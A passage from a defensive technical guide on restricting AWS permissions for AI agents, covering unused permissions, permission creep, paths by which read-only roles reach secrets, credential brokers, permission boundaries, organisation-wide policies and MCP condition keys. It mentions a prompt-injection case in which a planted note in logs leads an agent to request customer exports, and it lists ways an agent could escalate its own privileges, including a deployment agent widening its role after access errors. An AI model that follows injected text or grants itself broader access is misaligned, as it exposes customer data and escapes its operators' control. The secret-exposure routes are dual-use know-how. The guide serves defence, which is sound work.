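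This method can also miss rare calls. If the order service didn't crash between September and December, the agent had no reason to list the crash reports. If a type of failure happens at random times, once a year on average, a 90-day window has about a 78% chance of missing it (e^(−90/365) ≈ 0.78). An agent that investigates failures is close to the worst case for this method, since it is most useful in incidents that the shop hasn't seen recently. The method would work much better for a program that does the same work every night.

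The log is still useful for checking a policy written from the task. If the policy allows an action the agent hasn't used for a year, the shop can ask whether the task still needs it. If the agent keeps trying calls the policy doesn't allow, the shop can find out why. AWS recommends such a review every quarter.

### How many permissions go unused

Several companies have published figures on this. All of them sell, or sold at the time, products that find or remove excess permissions.

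- **Microsoft.** Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* (2024) used data from its own permissions product, which had found 209 million identities in customers' clouds in 2023. Those identities used 2% of the 51,000 permissions granted to them. With so many more identities than permissions, the 51,000 must be kinds of permission, not individual grants.
- **Sonrai.** Sonrai Security's *How AI Agents Accumulate Permissions Over Time and the Associated Security Risks* says that more than 90% of the permissions assigned to cloud identities go unused.
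- **Tenable.** Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) found that 18% of organisations had overprivileged roles that AWS's AI services could take on, and that 70% of roles for Bedrock agents were inactive. It also reports that 52% of non-human identities had critical excess permissions. The article gives 37% both as the share of human identities with such permissions and as the share of these non-human identities that were inactive, so that comparison needs some caution.
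- **Oso and Cyera.** Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions, and found that workers used 4% of them over 90 days. These are people's permissions in business applications, not cloud roles.

The figures consistently show that most permissions go unused, which is plausible despite the sellers' interest in that finding. A single managed policy can produce this result. If the order-service agent had ReadOnlyAccess and used only the five actions it needs, more than 99% of the entries in its policy would go unused.

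But these percentages are a poor measure of how dangerous a role is, because they count actions and mostly ignore resources. A role with the same five actions and `"*"` for every resource would count as using all its permissions, and it could open every file in every bucket. Oso acknowledges this in its definitions, where a worker who may read documents and reads one counts as using that permission fully. Oso therefore measures records separately, and found that workers opened 9% of the sensitive records they could reach.

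Oso advises companies to restrict permissions to modify, delete and export before restricting read-only access. This order makes sense for a person using a business application, where reading one record and exporting all of them are different permissions. The distinction is much weaker for an agent, which can pass on whatever it reads.

### Permission creep

Even a careful policy can gradually widen as engineers respond to access errors. Suppose the agent tries to list log groups during an incident and AWS denies the request. An engineer adds `logs:DescribeLogGroups`. A month later, the agent is denied permission to describe a database table, and the engineer adds that permission too. After the fourth error, somebody attaches ReadOnlyAccess to prevent more of them.

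AWS says a common mistake with agents is to respond to access errors by granting new permissions without checking whether the agent had a legitimate reason for the request, and then never revoking them. Oso describes the same pattern with people, who get access to finish a project or run a report and then keep it. A job change or departure prompts somebody to review a person's access, but Sonrai points out that agents have no equivalent events.

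Agents also produce more of these errors than ordinary programs do. A program that lacks a permission it needs fails at the same line every time, while an agent may try three other ways to reach its goal, each of which can cause another error. Many of those calls were never necessary. Some errors are also misleading. S3 can return "access denied" for a file that doesn't exist if the caller lacks general permission to list the bucket, so a mistyped file name can look like a missing permission.

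The most dangerous access-denied errors are the ones an attacker causes. If the agent follows the note in the failed-order attack and the narrow policy blocks it, the agent may report that it couldn't finish the investigation because it lacks access to the customer exports. An engineer who grants that access to be helpful lets the attack succeed.

For this reason, the engineer should first find out what led the agent to make the call. If it came from the engineer's question, the engineer should then check whether the agent could get the same information with the permissions it has. If it couldn't, the new statement should name one action and one resource, with a note of who added it and why. If the call came from text in a log, the shop should investigate it as an incident.

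Sonrai sells a different solution. When a request is denied, its system automatically messages a person through a chat tool to seek temporary permission. The permission expires after the task, so permissions can't accumulate. But Sonrai advertises approval "in seconds", which leaves little time to ask why an agent that investigates failed orders is trying to read the customer exports.

Removing permissions is slower than adding them. Access Analyzer can identify unused permissions, but someone still has to remove them, and Sonrai says that teams put this off because a wrong change can cause an outage. That fear is reasonable for a program that takes customers' orders, but less so for the order-service agent. If the shop removes an action the agent needs, an investigation fails, an engineer reads the log by hand, and the shop restores the action.

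## Keeping passwords, keys and tokens away from the agent

When the shop removes a permission from the agent's role, AWS refuses the agent's later requests that need it. But if the agent has already read the password to the main database, that password works until somebody changes it, regardless of any changes to the role.

A secret value is the password, key or token itself, not its name or description. Exposing one is usually worse than exposing ordinary data. A leaked customer export exposes only the records in it, while a leaked database password gives access to the whole database, including orders placed after the leak. The password also gives access that the agent's role never had. ReadOnlyAccess doesn't let a role query the shop's relational database, but anyone who has the password and can reach the database over the network can log in directly. IAM doesn't control that login, and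 CloudTrail doesn't record it.

Most companies keep their databases on a private network, which gives some protection against outsiders. But a key for an outside service, such as the shop's payment provider, often works from any computer.

Secret values also get copied. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists where a secret can end up once it enters an agent's context: the conversation history, logs, the agent's memory, code the agent writes, and error messages. Most of these are meant to keep text, so it is hard to be sure that every copy has been deleted. If the database password turns up in an agent's conversation, the shop should change it.

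### Secrets Manager and Parameter Store

AWS customers mostly keep secrets in Secrets Manager or Parameter Store, and ReadOnlyAccess opens the second much further than the first.

For Secrets Manager, version 185 of the policy allows `secretsmanager:Describe*`, `secretsmanager:List*` and `secretsmanager:GetResourcePolicy`. The agent can see that a secret called `prod/orders-db` exists and which principals are listed in its resource policy. Reading the secret's value requires `secretsmanager:GetSecretValue`, which AWS left out.

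That protection lasts only as long as nobody grants the agent the missing action, `GetSecretValue`. Security Boulevard's *Understanding the integration between KMS and Secrets Manager on AWS* (2023) describes a test in which a role with `GetSecretValue` but no KMS permission read a secret encrypted with the default key. The caller also needs the secret's ARN, which ReadOnlyAccess lets the agent look up. An engineer who adds `GetSecretValue` on `"*"` to fix one access error therefore lets the agent read every secret in the account that uses the default key.

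For Parameter Store, the policy allows `ssm:Get*`, which covers all the actions that return values. Parameter Store holds ordinary settings as plain text and also offers an encrypted type called SecureString. AWS describes what happens when a program reads one of these:

1. The program asks for the parameter by name. Unless it also asks for decryption, it gets the encrypted text, which is useless without the key.
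2. If it does ask for decryption, Parameter Store sends the encrypted text to KMS on the program's behalf.
3. KMS decrypts the text if the program's role may use the key, and Parameter Store returns the password in plain text.

The outcome therefore depends on the key. If nobody chooses one, Parameter Store uses the default key, `aws/ssm`. According to AWS's *Restricting access to Parameter Store parameters using IAM policies*, every IAM principal in the account may decrypt with this key, and customers can't change its policy. Decrypting with a customer-managed key requires an explicit permission, which ReadOnlyAccess doesn't include.

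| Where the password is | What a role with only ReadOnlyAccess can get |
|---|---|
| Parameter Store, plain text | The password |
| Parameter Store, SecureString with the default key | The password |
| Parameter Store, SecureString with a customer-managed key | Encrypted text, unless the key's own policy lets the role decrypt |
| Secrets Manager | The secret's name and description |

A policy can easily block some ways of reading a parameter and miss others. `GetParameterHistory` returns every version of a parameter, including the current one, so a role allowed to call it can read the password even if a policy denies the other three actions. Parameter names can also form paths, like folders. AWS warns that a role with access to the path `/shop` can request everything under it and receive `/shop/db-password`, even if a policy explicitly denies that parameter. An explicit deny still overrides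 any allow, but this one doesn't match the request, which names only `/shop`. AWS suggests denying `ssm:GetParameter*`, which covers all four actions. The deny also has to cover the path above the parameter.

### Reads that return credentials

A few actions in ReadOnlyAccess have names that suggest they return credentials, but their output depends on conditions that the policy's text doesn't show.

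`lightsail:GetBucketAccessKeys` is probably the least dangerous, although its name sounds the worst. Access keys for storage in Lightsail, AWS's simplified hosting service, have two parts, an ID and a secret. According to AWS's *GetBucketAccessKeys*, the action returns only the IDs. AWS shows the secret only once, when somebody creates the key.

`codeartifact:GetAuthorizationToken` returns a working token, valid for up to 12 hours, for CodeArtifact, a service that stores software packages. The caller also needs `sts:GetServiceBearerToken`, according to AWS's *GetAuthorizationToken*, and version 185 doesn't include that permission. A role can get the token only if another policy grants it, as a policy for developers who install packages might well do.

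Amazon Cognito can give an app's users temporary AWS credentials through an identity pool. The action `cognito-identity:GetCredentialsForIdentity` returns those credentials, and AWS describes it as a public operation that requires no AWS credentials. The caller needs a user's identity ID and, for a user who signs in through an outside provider such as Google, a token from that provider. ReadOnlyAccess therefore adds little, except that `cognito-identity:List*` helps the agent find the IDs. Denying the action wouldn't achieve much either, since the agent could make the same call without using its role. The shop has to control this in the pool, by giving guests a role with almost no permissions or by turning guest access off.

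The other Cognito action, `cognito-identity:GetOpenIdTokenForDeveloperIdentity`, is more serious. Companies with their own sign-in system use it to vouch for a user and get a token. AWS's *GetOpenIdTokenForDeveloperIdentity* says that IAM does check this call, and ReadOnlyAccess allows it. The action can also create a new identity in the pool, even though the policy is meant only for reading. According to AWS's *Developer-authenticated identities*, a program can exchange the token for temporary credentials of the pool's default role for signed-in users.

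If the shop signed in its customers this way, an agent with ReadOnlyAccess could get the role those customers use. That role might be harmless, or it might allow uploads to a bucket, which the agent's own role does not permit. An account without such a pool isn't exposed.

### Passwords outside the secret stores

Many passwords never reach either store, because a developer put them somewhere more convenient. These are the usual places, with the entries in version 185 that open them:

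| Place | Entry in ReadOnlyAccess | How a secret gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Settings of a Lambda function | `lambda:Get*` | A developer passes a password to the function as an environment variable |
| Start-up script of a server | `ec2:Describe*` | The script logs in to another system when the server starts |
| Output of remote commands | `ssm:Get*` | An engineer sets a password on a server, and the output repeats it |
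| Logs | `logs:Get*`, `logs:FilterLogEvents` | A program fails to connect and logs the whole connection string |
| Container images | `ecr:BatchGet*`, `ecr:Get*` | A developer copies a key file into the image |
| CloudFormation stacks | `cloudformation:Describe*` | Somebody enters a password as a setting of the stack |
| Infrastructure state files in S3 | `s3:Get*` | A tool such as Terraform records what it has built, including passwords |

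Deleting a secret from one of these places may not remove it. A container image has layers, and a key file that a developer deletes in a later layer is still in the earlier one. A bucket that keeps old versions of its files also keeps old state files, along with any secrets in them.

SpecterOps raised the example of command output. In one AWS account, its testers had recently used the read permissions for Systems Manager, the service that includes Parameter Store and remote commands, to gain higher privileges. In the article, SpecterOps doesn't say which secret they found. In the lab behind *From AWSLambda_ReadOnlyAccess to Full Compromise*, the server's password was in the CloudFormation stack twice, once as a setting that somebody had entered and once as an output. CloudFormation can mask a setting like this, but the password would still have been visible in the output.

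It is hard to know how many accounts have this problem. Kenney and colleagues cite the security company GitGuardian, which detected 23.8 million secrets in code published on GitHub during 2024, 25% more than the year before. That figure covers only public code, and some of the secrets may be old or dummies. Still, developers who leave keys in public code are unlikely to be more careful with the settings of a private Lambda function.

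### Denying access to secret values

The order-service agent's policy allows five actions, and none of them reads from Secrets Manager or Parameter Store. An explicit deny is still worth adding, because it stays in force if somebody later attaches ReadOnlyAccess during an incident:

```json
{
  "Sid": "NoSecretValues",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "secretsmanager:GetSecretValue",
    "secretsmanager:BatchGetSecretValue",
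    "ssm:GetParameter*",
    "ssm:GetCommandInvocation"
  ],
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

`BatchGetSecretValue` fetches several secrets at once, and `GetCommandInvocation` returns the output of a remote command. The star in `Resource` covers every path, so the agent can't get around the denial by requesting a higher one. It would be too broad for an agent that needs ordinary settings from Parameter Store. That agent's team could instead follow AWS's advice for the default key and deny `kms:Decrypt` on it, so the agent can still read plain-text settings.

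The deny is only a backstop. It covers the two secret stores and the output of remote commands but not a password in a Lambda function's settings, just as the deny on IAM actions in SpecterOps's scenario did not cover AWS Config. Anyone who can edit the role's policies can remove the deny.

Encrypting the database password with a customer-managed key adds a separate control, because the agent could then read the password only if somebody mistakenly gave it access to both the secret and the key. But this depends on the key policy, which is attached to the key and controls who may use it. According to AWS's *Default key policy*, if a program creates a key without a policy, KMS supplies one that leaves access to the account's IAM policies. Any role with `kms:Decrypt` on `"*"` can then use the key. Somebody could easily have given a role that permission so that it could read encrypted crash reports.

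The key policy should therefore name the roles that may decrypt, which for the database password means the order service's role. An example on AWS re:Post, AWS's question-and-answer site, lets two named principals manage a key and two others use it, while the account's root user keeps full access. But in a key policy, the root user's ARN normally stands for the whole account, so IAM policies can still grant access to the key unless a condition limits that ARN to the root user. The shop could also add an explicit deny for the agent's role to the key policy, which no IAM policy could override.

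If several programs share a key, a policy condition can limit each one to its own parameters. Parameter Store includes the parameter's ARN in every request to KMS, and AWS gives an example policy that allows decryption only when that ARN matches. The ARN also appears in CloudTrail, so the shop can see which parameter a role decrypted.

None of this protects passwords in readable settings, so the shop has to move them. AWS recommends keeping credentials in Secrets Manager. The function's settings then contain only the secret's name, and the function uses its own role to fetch the value when it runs. The shop should change each password after moving it, because the old value may survive in logs, images and earlier versions of files.

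### Secrets for coding agents

Some agents have to use a password to do their job, such as a coding agent that may need to connect to a test database. On 17 June, AWS (2026) acknowledged that developers' agents had been able to retrieve secrets in plain text without any guardrails, and it released a tool to prevent this.

The tool lets the agent write a reference to a secret in its command instead of the secret itself. A wrapper program replaces the reference with the real value and runs the command as a separate process, so the secret doesn't enter the agent's context. A hook checks the agent's tool calls before they run and blocks those that would fetch a secret directly.

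This prevents the most common accident, in which an agent retrieves a password to use it and leaves it in the conversation. It is much weaker against manipulation. AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* calls the tool a best-effort defence and "not a security boundary". The developer's identity still needs the `GetSecretValue` permission, so an agent that gets a request past the hook can read the secret. The hook also loads only when a session starts, so it doesn't protect sessions already open when the developer installed it. If the command prints the password, as a program in debugging mode might, the agent sees it in the output.

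### How a credential broker works

A credential broker holds a secret and makes the authenticated call for the agent, so the agent's role doesn't need permission to read the secret at all. Suppose the shop wants its agent to check how many orders are stuck waiting for payment, which only the main database can show:

1. The agent sends the broker the name of a connection, `orders-db`, and the request it wants to make.
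2. The broker checks which agent is asking. It relies on the agent's AWS credentials for this, because anyone can write a name into the text of a request.
3. It checks whether its policy allows this agent to make this request over this connection.
4. It fetches the database password from Secrets Manager under its own role.
5. It logs in to the database and runs the request. The database's address comes from the connection's settings, so the agent can't redirect the password to another server.
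6. It returns the result to the agent without the password.

The broker has to run separately from the agent, under a different role. If both ran in the same virtual machine, code the agent executed might be able to read the broker's memory or use its credentials.

The broker's usefulness depends on the third step. Without it, the website agent could name `orders-db` and get the same answers as the order-service agent. The broker would then be another confused deputy, using its authority on behalf of any program that sent it a request.

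### A test of one broker

Kenney and colleagues tested one such system, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. All five researchers work for Corvic AI, which makes the product. Code that an agent runs receives the name of a connection, and the vault adds the credential to requests for that connection's own address.

The researchers ran two experiments in the product's code sandbox, one with a connection to GitHub and the other with a connection to FRED, an economic data service. They wrote down the expected result of each check beforehand. They looked for the credential in the sandbox's environment variables, in 12 places where programs usually store credentials, and in the requests as the code prepared them. They also sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, to see whether the vault would attach the credential to a request for the wrong address. In another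 check, they tried to fetch cloud credentials from metadata services.

All 16 checks gave the expected result. The GitHub connection worked, so the sandbox didn't pass just because it lacked network access. The researchers found no credential in the sandbox or in the websites' replies, and both metadata services were unreachable.

The FRED connection failed because someone had set the vault to send the key in a header, while FRED expects it in the web address. No secret leaked, and the researchers reasonably scored the failure separately from the security checks, but one of only two connections didn't work.

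The vault kept credentials out of the obvious places, but the results don't show how it would hold up against an attacker, because the checks were fixed scripts and no one tried to manipulate a model into getting the credential. The researchers didn't test one of the first things an attacker would try, which is a redirect, where a permitted site sends the request on to another address. They also didn't verify how the vault stores its secrets or keeps different customers apart. They acknowledge these gaps and suggest running a standard prompt-injection benchmark against such a system. Corvic chose both the product and the checks, so someone else should probably run the benchmark.

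### What a broker leaves open

An agent that never sees a password can still misuse the connection. If `orders-db` logs in as a user who can read every table, a manipulated agent can read the customer table through the broker and send the rows out in its answer, as it could with a file from S3.

Kenney and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their own product. They scored eight threats by likelihood and impact, with a maximum of 25, before and after adding the vault. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and the score for prompt injection through material the agent reads fell from 25 to 12. The score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, the highest remaining, because the vault doesn't change what a valid token may do. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, but their order seems right.

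The broker's login account therefore needs least privilege too. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate identities for reading and writing, and a policy outside the model that checks details such as the operation, the amount of data and what the user is entitled to see. They also recommend that a person approve bulk exports and deletions.

The result returned through the broker can also contain secrets. A settings table in the database might hold the payment provider's key, and an error message might include the connection string with its password. The broker can remove known patterns such as authorisation headers, but it won't recognise every secret. It is safer to return only the fields the task needs and to replace detailed error messages with short codes.

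A broker also collects many secrets in one place. On 1 June 2024, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored for apps on its platform. It isn't known that the intruders used all of those secrets, but Hugging Face advised the affected customers to change their credentials.

### The order-service agent and the database password

The order-service agent doesn't need the database password. The shop can keep it in Secrets Manager under a customer-managed key that only the order service's role may use, and add the deny to the agent's role. It can also block network connections from the agent to the database, so the agent couldn't use the password even if it found it.

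The agent might still find the password in the material it has to read. The order service needs the password in memory to log in, and when a program crashes, the crash report often includes its environment variables and part of its memory. The service's log could also expose the password, particularly when the service can't reach the database. The policy rightly allows the agent to read both crash reports and logs, because that is its job.

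The shop can use a fake password to check whether the order service writes passwords to its crash reports or log. It puts the fake password in a test copy of the service, crashes the copy, cuts off its database, and searches the crash report and the log. If the fake password appears in either, the shop has to change what the order service writes. CloudWatch's masking may hide a password in the log, but it doesn't apply to crash reports in S3.

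If the shop later wants the count of stuck orders, it can probably use a small Lambda function instead of buying a broker. The function runs under its own role, fetches the password, and logs in as a database user who can read only the status and time of orders. It accepts a start time and an end time and returns a number. The agent's role gets one more action, `lambda:InvokeFunction`, on that function alone. AWS classes that action as "Write", so a strict read-only rule would forbid it, although it exposes far less than most of the reads in ReadOnlyAccess. An attacker who took over the agent through a delivery note could use the function to find out how many orders were waiting for payment.

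## Permission boundaries and organisation-wide limits

The order-service agent's role now has a narrow policy and a deny on secret values, but anyone who can edit the role can delete the deny or attach the broader ReadOnlyAccess policy. A permission boundary guards against this. It is a separate kind of policy that sets the most the role can do, whatever other policies people attach to it. The shop's security team can control the boundary and leave the rest of the role to the agent's developers.

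A boundary is easy to confuse with other policies because it uses the same language, but it grants no permissions. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user called Shirley. Her boundary allows everything in S3, CloudWatch and EC2, the virtual server service. Her only identity policy allows her to create IAM users. Shirley can't do anything, because her boundary doesn't permit creating users and no policy grants her access to the services it does permit.

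### How the limits combine

If a role has several identity policies, it can do whatever any of them allows. A boundary works by intersection, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, so an action has to be in both the identity policies and the boundary. Session policies, which narrow one session of a role, also work by intersection, as do service control policies, which an organisation sets on whole accounts. Leaving aside policies attached to resources, a role can do the following within one account:

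```
allowed = (identity policies ∩ boundary ∩ session policy ∩ service control policies)
          − everything that any policy explicitly denies
```

These limits apply only where someone has set them, so a role without a permission boundary can do whatever the other policies allow.

A permissions boundary can only reduce the permissions that identity policies give a role. It also adds another possible cause to check when a request fails. AWS's error messages often name the type of policy responsible, which helps an engineer who has just attached ReadOnlyAccess and can't see why the agent still gets an error.

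### A boundary for the order-service agent

Suppose the security team gives the agent's role this boundary:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": ["cloudwatch:*", "logs:*", "s3:*"],
    "Resource": "*"
  }]
}
```

The boundary lists the three services the agent uses to investigate, and it has the same form as Shirley's. It has no effect as long as the agent's own policy stays narrow.

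Then somebody attaches ReadOnlyAccess during an incident. The boundary still keeps the agent out of the payroll table and the second agent's memory, because it doesn't allow DynamoDB or AgentCore actions. But it allows every S3 action on every bucket, so the S3 reads that ReadOnlyAccess grants take effect, and the failed-order attack works as it did before.

A boundary that names resources would have stopped it:

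```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["cloudwatch:ListMetrics", "cloudwatch:GetMetricData"],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": { "StringEquals": { "aws:RequestedRegion": "eu-west-1" } }
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["logs:FilterLogEvents", "logs:GetLogEvents"],
      "Resource": [
        "arn:aws:logs:eu-west-1:111122223333:log-group:/shop/order-service",
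        "arn:aws:logs:eu-west-1:111122223333:log-group:/shop/order-service:*"
      ]
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-diagnostics",
      "Condition": { "StringLike": { "s3:prefix": "order-service/*" } }
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-diagnostics/order-service/*"
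    }
  ]
}
```

This table shows what the agent can do after the mistake, assuming that the exports don't have their own encryption key:

| Attempt | No boundary | Boundary naming services | Boundary naming resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a crash report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open a customer export | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search the payment service's log | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read the payroll table | Yes | No | No |
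| Read the second agent's memory | Yes | No | No |
| Delete a crash report | No | No | No |

The boundary that names services allows deletion in S3, but the agent can't delete a crash report because neither of its identity policies grants that permission. The boundary that names resources can't protect customers' names and addresses in the order service's own log, because the agent has to read that log.

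The example leaves out AgentCore's hosting permissions for brevity, but the real boundary has to include them or the agent won't start.

The security team also has to decide how much wider than the agent's policy the boundary should be. If the two match exactly, every small change needs two edits, often by two teams. The example boundary is slightly wider because it also permits `logs:GetLogEvents`, which reads a log in order, on the same log group, so the developers can add that action later without asking the security team. AWS permits using ReadOnlyAccess as the boundary, but that would allow far too much, and the boundary would widen whenever AWS added permissions to that policy.

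### When the resource has its own policy

Some resources, such as S3 buckets, secrets and DynamoDB tables, can have their own policies. A bucket policy, for example, can control who can read the bucket's files. Within one account, a grant in such a policy is usually enough to allow access, even if the caller's identity policy doesn't cover the resource.

A narrow identity policy therefore isn't a complete limit. If someone edits the exports bucket's policy to let the order-service agent's role read it, the agent can open the exports although its own policy hasn't changed. A boundary often stops this, but not always. According to AWS, the result depends on how the resource's policy names the caller:

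| Whom the resource's policy allows | Does the grant work if the boundary doesn't mention the resource? |
|---|---|
| The role, by its ARN | No |
| One session of the role, by the session's ARN | Yes |
| Everyone (`*`), with a condition that the caller uses this role | Yes |
| An IAM user, by its ARN | Yes |

An engineer could create the session case by accident. AWS's access-denied errors show the ARN of the caller's session, not the ARN of its role. An engineer who copies that ARN from the error into the bucket policy has written a grant that bypasses the boundary. The grant works as long as sessions have that name, which could be a long time if the agent's code always uses the same one.

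An explicit deny closes all these gaps because it overrides any allow. AWS gives the example of a user called Nikhil, whose boundary denies access to a bucket of logs and doesn't mention Secrets Manager. Nikhil can't write to the bucket even if the bucket's policy allows it, but can read a secret if the secret's policy allows it.

The shop can add this statement to the boundary:

```json
{
  "Sid": "NoOtherFiles",
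  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "s3:*",
  "NotResource": [
    "arn:aws:s3:::shop-diagnostics",
    "arn:aws:s3:::shop-diagnostics/order-service/*"
  ]
}
```

`NotResource` matches every resource except those listed, so the statement covers the exports and any bucket the shop creates later. The statement that denies access to secret values also belongs in the boundary, where the developers who edit the agent's policies can't remove it.

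Role trust policies and KMS key policies are stricter than bucket policies because they must explicitly allow the caller. An identity policy therefore can't grant access to a key unless the key policy allows IAM policies to do so.

Adding a boundary can also break existing access. Some older bucket policies use the `NotPrincipal` element to deny everyone except a listed role. AWS warns that such a deny always blocks a role that has a boundary, even if the role is on the list. If the crash-report bucket has a policy like that, the agent would lose access to the reports when the security team added the boundary. AWS recommends rewriting these policies to use a condition on the caller's ARN.

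### Agents that can change permissions

The order-service agent has no permission to change anything in IAM. An agent that deploys software may need some, because each new service needs a role. With those permissions, an agent can end up with far more access than its policy lists. This is self-escalation, and it can happen in several ways:

- **Editing a policy.** An agent that can attach policies to its own role can attach AdministratorAccess. Switching a policy to an older, more powerful version has the same effect, as in the lab attack that began with AWSLambda_ReadOnlyAccess.
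- **Creating a role.** The agent creates a role with every permission and a trust policy that lets the agent take it on.
- **Editing a trust policy.** The agent adds itself to the trust policy of a powerful role that already exists.
- **Passing a role to a service.** Whoever sets up a Lambda function chooses the role it runs under, and AWS checks that this person or program has `iam:PassRole` for that role. An agent that may pass any role can give a function an administrator's role and have the function do what the agent can't.

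An agent can do this without being under attack. A deployment agent that keeps getting access errors might attach a broader policy to its own role, since engineers fix such errors the same way.

AWS recommends a boundary on every agent role because it still limits the role's permissions if somebody changes the role's policies. This addresses only the first item on the list, provided the agent can't edit or remove its own boundary. The others remain because a request made under a different role is subject to that role's boundary, and a new role has none unless its creator adds one.

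The security team can solve the problem of new roles by letting the agent create them only with a boundary the team has chosen. In an example from AWS's guide, an administrator named María lets her colleague Zhang create users but requires a particular boundary on each one. When Zhang forgets to include the boundary, the request fails, and it succeeds once Zhang adds it. María's policies also stop Zhang from editing the boundary or removing it from any user.

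For a deployment agent that creates roles, the central statement could look like this:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["iam:CreateRole", "iam:AttachRolePolicy", "iam:PutRolePolicy"],
  "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/shop-apps/*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {
      "iam:PermissionsBoundary": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:policy/ShopAppBoundary"
    }
  }
}
```

The deployment agent can create roles and add policies to them only under the path `shop-apps`, and only if they have the boundary `ShopAppBoundary`. It can attach AdministratorAccess to one of these roles, but the role still can't do more than the boundary permits. The security team should put the statement that sets these limits in the agent's own boundary as well as its identity policy. Otherwise a later policy that allowed `iam:*` would remove them.

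The condition doesn't restrict `iam:PassRole` or changes to trust policies. The shop has to limit those to roles under `shop-apps` and make sure nobody puts a role without a boundary there. It also has to stop the agent from editing `ShopAppBoundary`.

AWS warns that Zhang, in this example, can create a user who can read S3 data that Zhang can't, so María is in effect trusting Zhang with that data. In the same way, the deployment agent can reach anything `ShopAppBoundary` permits by creating a role and using it. If that boundary lists whole services, an agent with no S3 permissions of its own can still get to the customer exports. A reviewer checking what the deployment agent can do should read `ShopAppBoundary` before the agent's own policy.

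AWS describes the predominant use of permission boundaries, which weren't designed for AI agents, as limiting the roles that developers create. AWS also uses them when outside products get temporary access to a customer's account. According to AWS's *Understanding permissions*, a boundary caps any role that such a product creates or manages through that access.

### Limits for a whole organisation

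A boundary covers one role, and someone has to remember to attach it. A company with many AWS accounts can join them into an organisation and set limits on all of them at once. AWS has two types of policy for this:

| | Service control policy | Resource control policy |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Users and roles in the organisation's accounts, wherever the resource is | Resources in the organisation's accounts, whoever makes the request |
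| Example | No role in these accounts may turn off CloudTrail | Nobody outside the organisation may read files in these buckets |
| What it doesn't limit | Outsiders whom a bucket policy lets in directly | The organisation's own roles when they use resources elsewhere |
| Services | Almost all | A shorter list, including S3, KMS and Secrets Manager |

Neither type of policy grants permissions. Both can apply to a single account, a group of accounts or the whole organisation, except for the management account, which owns the organisation. If the shop runs its agents in that account, it would have to move them to a member account before either policy could limit them.

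A company can write service control policies as allow lists or deny lists. It can use resource control policies only to deny access. AWS attaches a resource control policy called `RCPFullAWSAccess` that allows everything, and customers can't detach it.

In the Qubole attack, the attacker took on roles inside customers' accounts, so those customers' service control policies applied to everything the attacker did there. A policy that barred suppliers' roles from reading secrets would have stopped the attacker from reading them. A resource control policy that refused outsiders would probably not have helped, because the customers would have had to exempt Qubole from it.

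Service control policies are too coarse to describe one agent's job. A policy that denied every role access to the payroll table would also stop the payroll program. Service control policies suit rules that have few exceptions, such as letting only the security team remove a permission boundary. Without that rule, the engineer who attached ReadOnlyAccess and found that it didn't help might remove the boundary next.

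Service control policies can also cover all agents as a group. AWS suggests tagging every agent's role with the key `Usage` and the value `Agent`, and using the tag to find agent roles without boundaries. A service control policy can check the same tag, so the shop could deny every agent access to the customer exports in one statement. This would also cover future agents, as long as somebody tags their roles. The same policy should restrict who can change the tag, because removing it lifts the limit.

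A service control policy can block an agent's requests to buckets outside the organisation, but it doesn't apply if injected code uses the attacker's own credentials. The shop still needs the VPC endpoint policy to block those requests.

### Calls through AWS-managed MCP servers

All these limits apply to an identity, and engineers often share one with their coding agents. AWS points out that a permissions boundary on a shared role restricts the engineer as much as the agent.

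In 2026 AWS added a way to distinguish some of an agent's requests. It runs several MCP servers for customers, and it had launched four of them in preview at its re:Invent conference in late 2025. The most general one, the AWS MCP Server, can call more than 15,000 AWS operations, and AWS (2026) made it generally available on 6 May. When an agent sends a request through one of these servers, the server forwards it with the caller's own credentials and adds two condition keys, which policies can check. AWS described them on 2 March in *Understanding IAM for Managed AWS MCP Servers* (2026):

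- `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true if the request came through any AWS-managed MCP server.
- `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` holds the name of the server, such as `eks-mcp.amazonaws.com`.

AWS adds the keys itself, so the agent can't forge them. AWS's sample policy for S3 denies deletion through the servers but allows agents to read every file. This rule blocks a read instead:

```json
{
  "Sid": "NoExportsThroughMCP",
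  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-exports/*",
  "Condition": { "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" } }
}
```

An engineer whose role can read the exports can still open one directly, but an assistant using the same role through the MCP server can't. The shop can put the rule in the role's policy, in a permissions boundary, or in a service control policy that covers every engineer. AWS advises checking that a service supports the keys in resource control policies before relying on them there.

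In an example from Sonrai Security's *Enforcing AI Governance Across AWS Organizations*, an agent asked the MCP server to list the account's buckets, and a service control policy blocked the request. AWS returned an error that named the policy.

AWS says the first key is absent when somebody calls AWS directly, but its reference page gives the value as "false" in that case. A rule that denies requests when the value is "true" works either way, but a rule that allows requests only when the value is "false" could lock everybody out if the key is absent.

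An example rule in AWS's March post has a similar problem. It denies requests to EKS, AWS's service for running containers, unless the MCP server named in the request is the EKS one. IAM treats a "not equals" comparison as true when the key is missing, and direct requests don't include a server name, so the rule also blocks engineers who call EKS directly. AWS's later post adds a second condition that limits the deny to requests from MCP servers.

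Companies that blocked the server early on should also check their policies. They may have denied actions such as `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp`, which was how to block it at the time. AWS has since stopped using those actions, so the denies no longer have any effect, although the policies still appear to block the server.

### Calls from a shell

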